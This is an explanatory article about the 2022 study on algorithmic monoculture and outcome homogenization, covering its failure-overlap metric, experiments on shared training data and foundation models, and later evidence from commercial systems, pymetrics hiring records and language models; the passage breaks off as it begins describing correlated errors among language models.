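# Algorithmic monoculture and outcome homogenization: the 2022 study "Picking on the Same Person"

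## What the study asked and how it measures outcome homogenization

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers, such as employers, lenders or schools, rely on the same algorithm or very similar ones. One worry is that they may all reject the same person. Suppose a job applicant sends a résumé to every company in a field, and all the companies screen résumés with similar software. If one company's software gives the résumé a low score, the others' probably will too, and the applicant may get no interviews. If the companies used different software or different human readers, at least one might let the résumé through.

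In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues named this pattern outcome homogenization, proposed a way to measure it, and tested whether shared technology makes it worse. Rishi Bommasani, Ananya Kumar, Dan Jurafsky and Percy Liang worked at Stanford University, and Kathleen Creel, a philosopher and computer scientist, worked at Northeastern University. They published the study at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, and released a longer preprint with more philosophical discussion.

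### From the same algorithm to shared components

The word monoculture comes from farming, where a region that grows a single crop can lose all of it to a single disease. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) defined algorithmic monoculture as a state in which "many decision-makers all rely on the same algorithm". They showed that when two competing employers both adopt the same algorithm, their hires can be worse on average than if each had used its own judgement, even if the algorithm is more accurate. They mentioned the applicant who gets "locked out of the market" as a separate concern but did not model it.

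Bommasani and colleagues took up that separate concern in the 2022 study and widened the definition of monoculture to include systems that their developers built in similar ways. Competing companies' systems may have much in common even if a vendor customises its product for each client and each client combines the vendor's advice with other information. The hiring-software firm HireVue had about 700 corporate customers in 2021, including over 30% of the Fortune 100. In American college admissions, the policy researcher Alex Engler found between five and ten prominent vendors of enrolment software, with markedly similar methods.

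This makes monoculture a matter of degree and leads to a testable claim. The component-sharing hypothesis is that if deployed systems share components, outcome homogenization will increase, meaning that more people will get a bad outcome from every system. The study tests two components: training data, and foundation models, which are trained on broad data and then adapted by developers to many tasks. The hypothesis predicts only that more sharing will bring more homogenization. The authors say the absolute level will also depend on the data and on how the prediction tasks relate to one another.

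The abstracts of the study's two versions define outcome homogenization differently. In the conference proceedings, Bommasani and colleagues define it as the extent to which individuals or groups "experience the same outcomes across different deployments", so an applicant accepted by every employer and one rejected by every employer count equally. The preprint's abstract limits the term to negative outcomes from all decision-makers. This narrower definition applies to the results, because the introduction to the proceedings version also uses it and the formula in both versions counts only failures.

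Later papers use both wordings. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes the measure as capturing how far distinct systems exclude the same individuals, while *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), a paper on AI agents in freight markets, describes it as the same individuals receiving the same decision. The difference is large in practice. If three employers each independently reject 20% of applicants, about 51% of applicants will be accepted by all three and under 1% will be rejected by all three, so a count of "same outcomes" would mostly count acceptances.

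Outcomes can be homogeneous without any algorithm. Hiring managers with the same needs will want the same candidates, and managers with the same prejudices will pass over the same people. But human hiring still left some variety, because companies' needs differ, résumés are an imperfect guide to job performance, and two managers who favour the same group may pick different members of it.

Racial bias also varies between employers. The study cites a finding that 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions. The figure comes from *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, an experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies under distinctively Black or distinctively white names. They measured whether an employer contacted the applicant within 30 days, rather than interview decisions, and in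 the published version the most discriminating fifth of firms accounts for 46% of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Even with these corrections, an applicant whom those firms ignore may still hear from others. If every company used the same deterministic program with the same criteria, that variation would disappear.

### Building the measure

The study's measure, H, is built from a variable F, which is defined for each pair of person and decision-maker. F is 1 if the decision-maker failed the person and 0 if not. The analyst chooses what counts as failure. In hiring, it can be rejection, since people disagree about who deserved the job. In the study's experiments, it is any wrong prediction, so someone a model wrongly rates as a good credit risk also counts as failed.

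Averaging F over all the people who face one decision-maker gives that decision-maker's failure rate, FAIL. For a single person, multiplying F across all the decision-makers gives 1 only if every one of them failed that person. The average of this product over everybody is the rate of systemic failure. This rate goes up whenever decision-makers become less accurate or more selective, even if they have no tendency to converge on the same people. Bommasani and colleagues therefore divide it by the rate that unrelated failures would produce, the independence baseline:

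H = (share of people whom every decision-maker fails) ÷ (FAIL₁ × FAIL₂ × … × FAILₖ)

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which shares four of the 2022 study's five authors, explains the baseline more plainly. It compares how often firms X, Y and Z all reject the same applicant with how often all three reject when each considers a different, randomly chosen applicant.

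If three employers each reject 20% of the same 1,000 applicants, and their decisions are independent, the expected share rejected by all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 8 people. H is the observed number divided by the expected number, so if all three actually reject 40 people, H is 40/8 = 5. If the employers use one algorithm with one cut-off on the same résumés, they reject the same 200 people and H is 25. H is 1 when the observed number equals the expected number, and 0 when no applicant is rejected by all three.

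The example holds each employer's rejection rate fixed, which suits a screening stage but not the final number of hires. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) points out that with a fixed number of jobs, monoculture leaves as many people jobless as polyculture, in which employers use different algorithms.

H measures how much failures concentrate on the same people, not how many people fail everywhere. If three employers each reject 80% of applicants independently, they shut out 512 of the 1,000, but H is only 1. In the earlier case, 40 people are shut out and H is 5. The authors chose this measure because they cared most about accurate systems, where a good overall record can hide a few people whom every system gets wrong. Judging the extent of exclusion also requires the raw rate at which people fail everywhere.

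H also doesn't distinguish deserved rejections from undeserved ones. "Picking on the Same Person" gives the example of someone who applies for work as a lawyer without having passed the bar exam.

The basic formula also assumes that every person deals with every decision-maker once. The appendix covers the more realistic case in which each person has their own list of decision-makers. The numerator then counts the people who fail with every decision-maker on their list, and the denominator is the average, across people, of the product of the failure rates on each person's list.

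### The ceiling on H

The maximum value of H depends on the failure rates and the number of decision-makers. Anyone who fails at every decision-maker also fails at the one with the lowest failure rate, so the rate of systemic failure can't exceed that lowest rate. If k decision-makers all have failure rate f, the rate of systemic failure is at most f, and H is at most f/fᵏ, or 1/f^(k−1).

| Rejection rate | Employers | Rejected by all, of 1,000, if independent | Rejected by all, at most | Highest possible H |
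|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 125 | 500 | 4 |
| 20% | 2 | 40 | 200 | 5 |
| 20% | 3 | 8 | 200 | 25 |
| 5% | 3 | 0.125 | 50 | 400 |

If two employers each reject 20% of applicants, an H of 5 therefore means they reject exactly the same people. For three such employers, 5 is a fifth of the maximum, and for three who each reject half their applicants, it is impossible. Bommasani and colleagues divided by the baseline so that they could compare systems of different accuracy. The comparison works at independence, where H is always 1, but above 1 the same H can reflect very different degrees of overlap. Low failure rates also make H unstable. In the last row of the table, the baseline is one eighth of a person, so H is 0 if nobody is rejected by all three employers and 8 if one person is.

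The appendix discusses several alternatives to H. For two decision-makers, H is the observed rate divided by the baseline, while the covariance of their failures is the observed rate minus the baseline. The paper uses the ratio because covariance depends more directly on the absolute size of the failure rates. The Pearson correlation rescales the covariance. For two decision-makers with equal failure rates, it reaches 1 whenever they fail exactly the same people, so its maximum does not vary with the failure rate as H's does. The paper acknowledges that such a normalisation may turn out to be preferable, but keeps H because it is simple and has a direct interpretation in terms of probability.

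"Picking on the Same Person" gives more space to a measure called MinExp, which works for any number of decision-makers. Results are scored as losses, so lower is better. MinExp takes each person's lowest loss from any decision-maker, averages these over people, and divides by the average loss of the single best decision-maker. When results are simply failure or no failure, the numerator is the same as in H, and MinExp runs from 0 to 1. In the example with three employers, 40 people rejected by all gives 0.04/0.2 = 0.2, and the shared algorithm gives 1. The drawback is that independence has no fixed value in MinExp. It is 0.04 when the employers each reject 20% and 0.25 when they each reject half. The paper recommends looking at MinExp too when losses are comparable, and describes it as especially natural where people can choose among services, as with voice assistants, because one good option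 may be enough.

### Measuring groups

To compute H for individuals, a researcher must follow the same person from one decision-maker to the next. Privacy rules often prevent this, and sometimes the decision-makers have no people in common, as with employers in different states. The group version needs only the failure rate of each group at each decision-maker. It multiplies those rates within each group, takes a weighted average over groups, and divides by the same baseline as before:

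H for groups = Σ [W(g) × FAIL₁(g) × … × FAILₖ(g)] ÷ (FAIL₁ × … × FAILₖ)

Here W(g) is the weight of group g, and the study uses three weightings. "Uniform" gives every group the same weight. "Worst" puts all the weight on the group with the highest rate of systemic failure, which an average could hide. "Average" weights groups by how common they are, but its formula multiplies a group's shares across the datasets, which heavily favours majorities. If one group makes up 80% of the people in each of three datasets and another makes up 20%, the smaller group gets a weight of about 1.5%.

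The individual value of H can be higher or lower than the group value. "Picking on the Same Person" illustrates this with four imaginary people and two models. Alice and Angelique form one group, and Bob and Bernardo form the other. In one case, both models get Alice and Bob wrong and the other two right. Both models fail the same half of the people, and each model's failure rate is 0.5, so the individual H is 0.5/(0.5 × 0.5) = 2. Within each group, however, each model fails one of the two members, so the product of the failure rates is 0.25 and the group H is 0.25/0.25 = 1.

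In the other case, the first model gets only Alice and Bob wrong, and the second gets only Angelique and Bernardo wrong. The models never fail the same person, so the individual H is 0. The failure rates within the groups have not changed, so the group H is again 1. Multiplying group rates treats the members of a group as interchangeable, so the group H can reflect only how much the models' failures fall on the same groups. An auditor with only group data could not tell the two cases apart.

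### Harder cases and the choice of baseline

An H above 1 means that failures fall on the same people more often than would be expected from the failure rates alone. H can exceed 1 even when the decision-makers share nothing, because some people are more likely to fail with all of them. Suppose two employers decide independently, and each rejects 10% of applicants with strong records and 50% of those with weak records. If half the applicants are in each group, the proportion rejected by both employers is half of 0.1² plus half of 0.5², or 0.13. Each employer rejects 30% of applicants overall, so the baseline is 0.3², or 0.09, and H is about 1.44.

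When two employers apply the same probability to any given applicant, H equals 1 plus the variance of those probabilities across applicants divided by the square of their mean. H therefore exceeds 1 whenever the probabilities vary. It rises with more employers, reaching about 6.4 with five employers and the same two kinds of applicant, even though the employers share no algorithm or dataset.

Software engineers met this problem when they hoped to make critical systems safe by having separate teams write versions of the same program. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modelled how such versions tend to fail together. Their key idea, as *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains it, is that some inputs are harder than others, so the failures of separately developed versions cannot be independent. Human experts also tend to fail together. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed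 Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found more homogeneous outcomes among board-certified dermatologists than among the machine-learning models on one set of skin images.

In their 2026 paper on hiring, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues defended the baseline with data from fictitious applications that Kline, Rose and Walters had sent out. Rejections by several employers were about as common in that data as they would be if employers decided independently. But the experimenters had designed the résumés to be equally appealing apart from the traits under study, so the data contained few harder cases. This agreement with the baseline is therefore little evidence about real applicants, whose records vary widely.

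The objection matters little when H is used in a controlled comparison. If two sets of models face the same people with the same failure rates, but the models in one set share more components, the harder cases are present in both sets and can't explain a difference in H. The maximum possible H is also the same for both. A single high H measured in deployed systems is much weaker evidence of monoculture. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that finding high homogenization could itself justify demands for transparency, so that auditors can look for a hidden monoculture behind it, but an audit might find only that some applicants had weaker records.

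The obvious remedy is a baseline that allows for harder cases. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) tried this in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* and found that it creates new problems. (Manish Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 definition.) They studied language models answering multiple-choice questions, and tested earlier measures of excess agreement rather than H, which likewise makes no allowance for difficulty. One dataset covered 72 models and 14,042 questions, the other 451 models and 11,994 questions. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing in which the chance of a right answer depends on both the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. When the baseline accounted for difficulty, the excess agreement between models shrank substantially, and for some pairs it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

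A second experiment complicates this apparent evidence against monoculture. Because the difficulty of a question isn't known in advance, the method infers it from which models get the question wrong. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training, the excess agreement fell to the level of noise because the analysis attributed their common mistakes to hard questions. As they added models from other developers, the OpenAI models began to look correlated again. The method can therefore miss similarity when all the models in the pool are very similar.

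The same ambiguity applies to the two employers above. The weaker half of applicants may really be weaker, or both employers may have learned from the same skewed records, which mark those people down for no good reason. In the second case, correcting for "difficulty" would remove the very effect that the component-sharing hypothesis predicts. H also depends on the choice of population, since it is 1 within either half of the applicants and 1.44 only when the halves are pooled.

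Jo and colleagues also prove that statistics alone cannot solve the problem. Any pattern of joint success and failure will look like independence if the baseline includes enough hidden factors. Researchers will therefore see monoculture everywhere if their baseline is too simple and nowhere if it is too flexible. They have to decide on theoretical grounds which sources of agreement not to count as monoculture. Jo and colleagues advise them to justify that decision and their choice of models and questions, repeat the analysis under several reasonable baselines, and investigate any differences in the results.

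In their own data, Jo and colleagues could not tell whether there was monoculture among the 72 models. The 451 models, a more varied collection, fell into two clusters that matched developer and model family rather than the subjects the models were good at. Jo and colleagues took this as evidence of some real monoculture.

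## What the 2022 experiments found about shared data and shared models

In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues ran one set of experiments on shared training data and another on shared foundation models. Sharing data usually made outcomes more homogeneous. Sharing a foundation model did not consistently do so, and in the image tests, the models built without one failed together the most. The experiments used simple classifiers for tables of personal records, and foundation models from 2019 and 2021 that the researchers adapted by further training rather than by writing prompts.

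### Shared training data

Each experiment simulates a small society in which a person faces two or three decision-makers. Each decision-maker is a model that predicts one fact about the person, and systemic failure occurs when every model's prediction about that person is wrong.

The study used three datasets. German Credit contains 1,000 loan contracts, and its two tasks are to predict whether the borrower is a good or bad risk and whether the loan exceeds 2,000. ACS PUMS contains US census survey records on 3.6 million people, with 286 features per person. Its three tasks are to predict whether someone has a job, how their income compares with the poverty threshold, and whether they have health insurance. The appendix adds LSAC, a dataset on 21,790 law students, with two tasks.

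German Credit has a poor reputation as a record of real lending. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) explain in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* that its popular release reverses the code for foreign workers, so that fewer than 5% of the borrowers appear to be German, and that the borrowers' sex can't be recovered. These errors would invalidate a comparison between men and women, but they do less damage here because the study used German Credit to follow individuals, and a classifier can learn from a column even if the documentation mislabels it.

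The researchers compared two ways of supplying the training data. In the "fixed" design, they drew n people at random and trained the models for all the tasks on those same people. In the "disjoint" design, they drew a separate set of n people for each model, with no overlap. In both designs, each model learned from the same amount of data from the same source. The researchers repeated the comparison with logistic regression, support vector machines, gradient-boosted trees and small neural networks. For every value of n they ran 25 trials, with five training runs on each of five random samples.

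The fixed design generally gave a higher H across the three datasets and four kinds of model, while error rates in the two designs were nearly identical. This is the study's best evidence for the component-sharing hypothesis. Both designs faced the same harder cases, so these can't explain the difference in H. Checking only the models' accuracy would not have revealed that difference.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* explains how this can happen. Suppose 1% of qualified people have an unusual kind of record, and a model needs at least one such record in its training data to classify them correctly. A random sample of 100 people has about a 37% chance of containing none. If three models share that sample, the chance that all three lack such a record is also 37%. If each has its own sample, the chance falls to 0.37³, or about 5%. With samples of 1,000, the chance that any one sample misses the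 group is less than 1 in 20,000, so sharing hardly matters. *Monoculture Robust Learning* assumes that all the models perform the same task, unlike those in the 2022 study, but a gap in shared data could cause errors in models for related tasks in the same way.

The 2022 results fit this account only in part. Bommasani and colleagues report that the two designs converged as the training sets grew, as one would expect. The effect was especially strong for small training sets of census data. But they found no consistent trend in H itself as the data grew. They also report in the appendix that on LSAC and German Credit a gap in H remained after the error rates had converged.

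In parts of the census results for logistic regression, however, the disjoint design was as homogeneous as the fixed one, or more so. The abstract's claim that data sharing "reliably exacerbates homogenization" is therefore a little strong. The authors suggest that randomness in training and unstable counts of systemic failures may explain these exceptions. German Credit, a small dataset, illustrates the second problem. If two models were tested on 200 contracts and each misclassified a quarter of them, we would expect 12.5 joint failures if their errors were independent, and three more or fewer would change H by 0.24. Averaging over 25 trials helps, but all the trials draw on the same 1,000 contracts.

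The disjoint design tests only a mild form of diversity. Two banks with separate records have different customers, products and past policies, whereas the disjoint models learned from random samples of one population. They also used the same kind of classifier, which can produce common mistakes. Jo and colleagues later trained 57 models on an income task from census data and found that the random forests (models that combine many decision trees) shared errors when compared with other kinds of model. The 2022 experiment therefore isolates the effect of training on exactly the same people. It can't measure how much homogenization would disappear if decision-makers chose their data and models independently.

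### Individuals and racial groups

The census survey records people's self-reported race in nine categories, so the researchers could calculate H for individuals and for racial groups from the same predictions. H was consistently higher for individuals than for racial groups, where it stayed near 1 and barely changed with the size of the training set.

A racial audit can therefore miss people whom every model fails. If three models are all wrong about the same 10% of people in every racial group, group H is 1 while individual H is 100. Bommasani and colleagues point out that an audit using finer groups, such as race and sex combined, could still miss systemic failures unless each group contained only one person.

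For two models, if the groups are weighted by their share of the population, individual H exactly equals group H plus a term for how far the models' failures coincide within groups. The census result, which involves three models, likewise suggests that most of the overlap was among people of the same race. It doesn't show why the models failed on the same people. Some of those people may have had records that would mislead almost any model, as when a well-paid worker's age and occupation suggest a low income.

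Group H can be near 1 even when the models' error rates differ substantially between racial groups. If half the population faced an error rate of 30% on each of three tasks and the other half faced 20%, group H would be only about 1.12. The disparity looks small because the metric multiplies and averages the group rates, so an auditor would still need to examine each group's error rates directly.

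### Shared foundation models

For the second set of experiments, the researchers ranked training methods by how much of a foundation model the resulting models share. Linear probing leads to the most sharing, because it keeps all the foundation model's weights and trains only a simple classifier on top. Fine-tuning starts from the same weights but can change all of them. Training from scratch uses no foundation model.

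*BitFit* (Ben Zaken, Goldberg and Ravfogel, 2021) introduced a method of the same name that falls between probing and fine-tuning in how much of the model it trains. The method trains the task's classifier and the model's bias terms, which are constants the network adds at each step of its calculation, and freezes everything else. The bias terms make up less than 0.1% of the parameters, but Ben Zaken and colleagues found that adjusting them alone could give about the same accuracy as full fine-tuning.

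The image experiments used CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text from the web, and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. One model predicted whether the person in a photograph was wearing earrings, and the other predicted whether the person was wearing a necklace. The researchers compared probing and fine-tuning CLIP with training a network of the same design from random starting weights. They calculated H for individuals and for groups defined by hair colour and by whether the person had a beard.

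The language experiments used RoBERTa-base and four collections of English text: film reviews from IMDB, news articles from AG News, a Yahoo dataset, and posts labelled for hate speech from a white supremacist forum. The researchers compared probing, BitFit and fine-tuning. In both sets of experiments, they trained all the models for the same number of passes through the data and ran each method with five random seeds.

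The hypothesis predicts that models that share more will have more homogeneous failures. In this table, 1 marks the most homogeneous method.

| Method | Foundation-model weights left unchanged | Predicted order | Images | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | All | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| BitFit | About 99.92% | 2 | Not tested | About level with fine-tuning |
| Fine-tuning | None | 3 | 3 | About level with BitFit |
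| From scratch | No foundation model | 4 | 1 | Not tested |

As predicted, probing produced more homogeneous outcomes than fine-tuning for both images and language. But training from scratch, which was predicted to be the least homogeneous method, was the most homogeneous in every image comparison.

Bommasani and colleagues conjecture that shared data caused this effect. The models built from scratch were trained only on CelebA and may have picked up its peculiarities. CLIP had already been trained on a much larger and more varied set of images, which may have kept the models built on it from doing the same. On this view, a foundation model can make failures less alike by reducing the influence of a narrow, shared dataset.

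The conjecture is reasonable, since the models trained from scratch had no shared foundation model but still shared a network design and all their training photographs. However, the study has no experiment that separates the two explanations. One way to do so would be to train the earrings model and the necklace model from scratch on different halves of CelebA. If shared photographs caused the high H, H should fall.

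CelebA has peculiarities that a model could learn. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, had two people re-examine at least 500 photographs for each label they audited. The reviewers judged the label wrong in 55.8% of the photographs marked as showing a necklace and 17% of those marked as showing earrings, against 3% for eyeglasses. They saw cropped faces, so some of the missing necklaces may be visible in the full pictures. But the original labels also contradict one another. Wu and colleagues found conflicting necklace labels in 316 of 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces and conflicting earring labels in 333, compared with 10 for eyeglasses.

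These errors can also make correct predictions count as failures. If a photograph has the wrong label for both earrings and necklace, two models that classify it correctly will be recorded as a systemic failure. All three training methods used the same labels, so this can't by itself explain why training from scratch came first, but it makes the level of H in these tests hard to interpret.

Another weakness is that the design did not keep error rates equal across methods, whereas they were nearly equal in the data-sharing experiments. A network with random starting weights has more to learn than one that starts from CLIP, yet both made the same number of passes through the data. The highest possible H depends on the error rates, so comparing H across methods may not be fair.

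Bommasani and colleagues say the language results fell in the order their hypothesis predicted, but the support is weaker than that suggests. BitFit leaves almost as much of RoBERTa unchanged as probing does, so the two should have had similar results if the amount of sharing were what mattered. Instead, BitFit's results were similar to those of fine-tuning. The authors conclude that the number of shared parameters is the wrong way to think about model sharing. Changing a few well-placed parameters may alter a model's behaviour as much as changing them all, though the experiment did not test this directly.

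The language experiments also had no models trained from scratch, so they don't show whether building on RoBERTa makes failures more or less alike. They do show that the choice of adaptation method matters. Because a film review and a news article don't concern the same person, the researchers could calculate homogenization only for groups, which they formed by automatically sorting the texts by binary gender.

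To explain why sharing data and sharing models gave such different results, the authors note that the first experiments used small models and tables of records, while the second used large networks and images or text. Systems built on the same foundation model also indirectly share its training data. On a conference poster summarising the work, the authors concluded that researchers need to consider distribution shift, the difference between the data a model learned from and the data it later faces.

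### Accuracy and unfairness

The researchers also checked whether group H only repeats what existing measures show. They correlated its three versions, which weight groups differently, with accuracy (here, the rate of systemic failure expected under independence) and with unfairness (how much systemic failure rates vary between groups). Each table cell gives R², which shows how well a straight line fits the relationship, followed by Spearman's ρ, which shows how similarly the two measures rank the systems.

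| Version of group H | Accuracy, images | Unfairness, images | Accuracy, language | Unfairness, language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.0, 0.09 | 0.0, 0.8 | 0.06, −0.22 | 0.02, 0.09 |
| Uniform | 0.0, −0.02 | 0.0, 0.74 | 0.0, 0.19 | 0.0, −0.01 |
| Worst group | 0.05, 0.1 | 1.0, 0.82 | 0.02, 0.13 | 0.13, 0.47 |

Homogenization correlates only weakly with accuracy in every case, as Bommasani and colleagues intended when they divided by the independence baseline. Its link with unfairness is less settled. They call the worst-group measure strongly correlated with unfairness for both images and language, but the R² for language is 0.13, so a straight line explains only 13% of the variation.

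Even the 1.0 for images should be read with caution, because a perfectly linear relationship would also make the rankings agree perfectly, giving a ρ of 1 rather than 0.82. A few extreme systems probably dominate the fit. The image figures cover 45 systems, but these combine three training methods, five random seeds and three ways of grouping people, so each trained model is counted three times. The language figures cover 15 systems.

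How the groups are weighted can matter as much as the choice of model. For language, the average and uniform versions of H had a rank correlation of −0.47, so systems that looked more homogeneous on one tended to look less so on the other. The authors attribute the difference to the female group having far fewer texts, since that group counts for half of the uniform version and much less of the average one.

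### From wrong predictions to real harm

The image experiments originally had four tasks, but the researchers dropped two easy ones because no one failed all four, which made H zero whatever the training method. This is a serious problem for a measure meant especially for accurate systems. If four models each make errors on 5% of photographs and those errors are independent, we would expect one systemic failure in 160,000 photographs, and CelebA has only about 203,000. Removing the easy tasks left the researchers with systemic failures to measure, but it also limited the results to tasks on which the models often failed.

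The failures were wrong predictions, which do not necessarily harm anyone, as when software overlooks a necklace. The authors acknowledge that systemic failures on their fairness datasets may have no direct social consequence. They chose those datasets because they come from settings where researchers have documented other kinds of inequity.

The tasks also differ from the example that motivates the study, in which an applicant sends one résumé to three employers who are all deciding much the same thing. In the census experiment, the models make three different predictions about each person, about work, income and insurance. The definition of H allows for different tasks, and one person may well deal with an employer, a welfare office and an insurer. But models with different tasks have different correct answers to learn, even if they train on the same people. Sharing might therefore have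 a larger effect when the task is also the same, but the 2022 experiments don't measure how much larger. A year later, *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* examined that situation, using commercial systems that had all judged the same inputs on the same task.

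## Evidence since 2022 from deployed systems and language models

In 2023, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues moved from studying models trained by researchers to studying commercial products in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*. They used an existing audit of systems from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and others. The audit covered three tasks: recognising emotions in faces, recognising spoken commands, and judging whether a text is positive or negative. It included eleven datasets, and three competing systems had processed the same items for each task.

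In every dataset, all three systems failed on the same item more often than the independence baseline predicts. On one set of spoken commands, their error rates were 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on about 2.7% of recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%, which gives an H of about 4.9. The rate of joint failure was often about half the error rate of the best system, so when the best system failed a user, there was only about an even chance that at least one of the other two would work.

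Improvements to a single system did little for the users whom every system failed. Toups and colleagues looked at cases where one system became noticeably more accurate from one year to the next. On average, both rivals also failed on 27% of the items that system had first got wrong, but on only 10% of the items it then corrected.

The researchers could not test whether shared components caused the overlap, because the vendors disclose little about their systems. Harder cases explain part of the overlap. Joint failures on faces were more common where human annotators disagreed about the emotion, but the systems also failed together on some faces that nearly all the annotators labelled the same way. In a separate test on 656 skin images, two diagnostic models failed together no more often than chance predicts on the images that two dermatologists had both diagnosed correctly.

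### One vendor, 156 employers

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) studies a situation much closer to that of an applicant who sends one résumé to many employers. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. The records run from December 2018 to December 2022 and cover 3,372,132 people, who sent 4,197,168 applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

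Applicants play 12 or 16 games that measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed, trust and planning. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game records of at least 50 current employees in the role from a random selection of records in its own database. The model then gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as a recommendation. A high score therefore means that an applicant plays more like the client's employees than like pymetrics's general pool, but it doesn't directly predict how well they would do the job.

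On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues treat these as rejections, because each position drew an average of 2,404 applications and recruiters could hardly have read them all. The researchers don't know what the employers decided.

Most pymetrics models differed but had a lot in common. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics built all the models by the same method. It also reused each person's game results for any application in the next 330 days. This is monoculture in the wider sense of the 2022 study. Monoculture in the narrower sense also occurred, because 42 models served more than one employer. Anyone who applied to two employers that used the same model got the same score from both, though very few applicants did so.

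### How many people the models rejected everywhere

About 84% of applicants applied only once, so the evidence comes from the rest. Of the 35,712 people who applied to exactly four positions, the models rejected 10% from all four. Of those who applied to ten, the models rejected 4% from all ten. Both figures are above the independence baseline. As a rough guide, if every position independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, about 3% of people would be rejected from all four and 0.02% from all ten. If every position rejected half, the figures would be 6% and 0.1%.

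Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% figure for that group represents about 21 people. Given sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2.6% to 6.1%. Even the low end is far above what independence predicts, which is at most one person in the group.

A more serious concern is that frequent applicants are not typical. People who find work stop applying, so those who apply many times probably include a larger share of people whom the models tend to reject. That could raise the observed rate above the baseline even if the models' errors were unrelated.

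A simulation avoids this problem. The researchers drew 1,000 applicants at random and had pymetrics run their stored game results through its other models. This produced results for 939 people and 495 models. No one failed every model, and 52 models (about 11%) recommended the least successful person.

Nobody applies for every job, so the researchers also simulated a wider but still plausible search. For each person, they listed every model that had assessed someone who shared at least one model with that person. These lists averaged 145 models, whereas people had actually faced an average of 1.23. They then drew models at random from each list. It took 25 applications to bring the share of people rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Getting an interview would take more applications, since a recommendation only puts an application in front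 of a human recruiter.

A few people with a low chance of acceptance by any model could account for much of the gap between 10 and 25 applications. If the least successful person in the simulation applied to 25 of the 495 models at random, all 25 would reject them about 6% of the time. If two in every hundred people had the same odds, they alone would keep the overall rate of rejection by all 25 above 0.1%.

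### Why the same people failed

The results clearly show that pymetrics models tended to reject the same people. The researchers couldn't determine how much of this came from sharing a vendor, because they had no record of how unrelated screening systems would have judged the same applicants.

The reuse of game results is one likely cause. If someone plays badly because they are tired or misunderstand the instructions, that result counts in every application they make for the next 330 days. With separate tests, a bad result would affect only one employer's decision. Another likely cause is real differences between applicants, which raise H even among unrelated decision-makers. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' quality or of how well the models predict performance, and they acknowledge that this limits their finding on homogenization.

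The main argument that the pattern is special to algorithmic hiring rests on a comparison with Kline and colleagues' experiment, which used fictitious applications. In that experiment, the rate at which applicants were rejected everywhere did not differ significantly from the rate expected if employers decided independently (p = 0.69). But the résumés were equally appealing and lacked most of these differences.

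The way the researchers matched the résumés further weakens the comparison. The experiment generally did not send the same résumé to several employers, so Bommasani and colleagues treated résumés as one person's if they shared a name and nine other characteristics, such as race, gender, age group and club memberships. Other details could differ, and the matching could hide agreement among employers about those details. Some of the groups are also small. Of the 124 "people" with ten applications, about four failed everywhere, compared with about eight expected.

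The comparison therefore can't show that ordinary hiring is free of homogenization. A better test would follow real people who applied both to employers that share a vendor and to employers that don't.

### Racial disparities by position

The study also looked for adverse impact, which US employment guidance defines as a statistically significant gap in which a group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the rate for the most selected group. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier pooled all the company's applications and found no adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues also found none in the pooled data, but they did find it when they tested each position separately, as the guidance intends. They included only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race, and corrected for the number of tests.

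| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all positions pooled | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% | 1.56% | 0.82% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.70% | 18.53% | 2.03% | 1.09% |

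The last two rows are easy to confuse. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the authors' summary, gives 26% as the share of Black applicants who applied to these positions, but 26% is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to them. Neither figure is the share of people the models rejected, or the share they rejected everywhere. The models recommended many of the Black applicants for these positions. If they had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more applications would have gone forward, about 7% of all applications from Black applicants.

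The study can't support the summary's further claim that the tools "increase racial bias", because it doesn't compare them with what the same employers would have done without them. It does show that a vendor can pass a pooled audit while dozens of its models fall short of the four-fifths standard. About 60% of applicants did not report their race, so the true number of positions that fall short may be higher.

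### Language models that make the same mistakes

The pymetrics records end in 2022, before employers began using large language models to read applications. An employer can choose among many such models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this choice guarantees variety, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. One had 71 models and 14,042 questions, and the other had 349 models and 12,032 questions.

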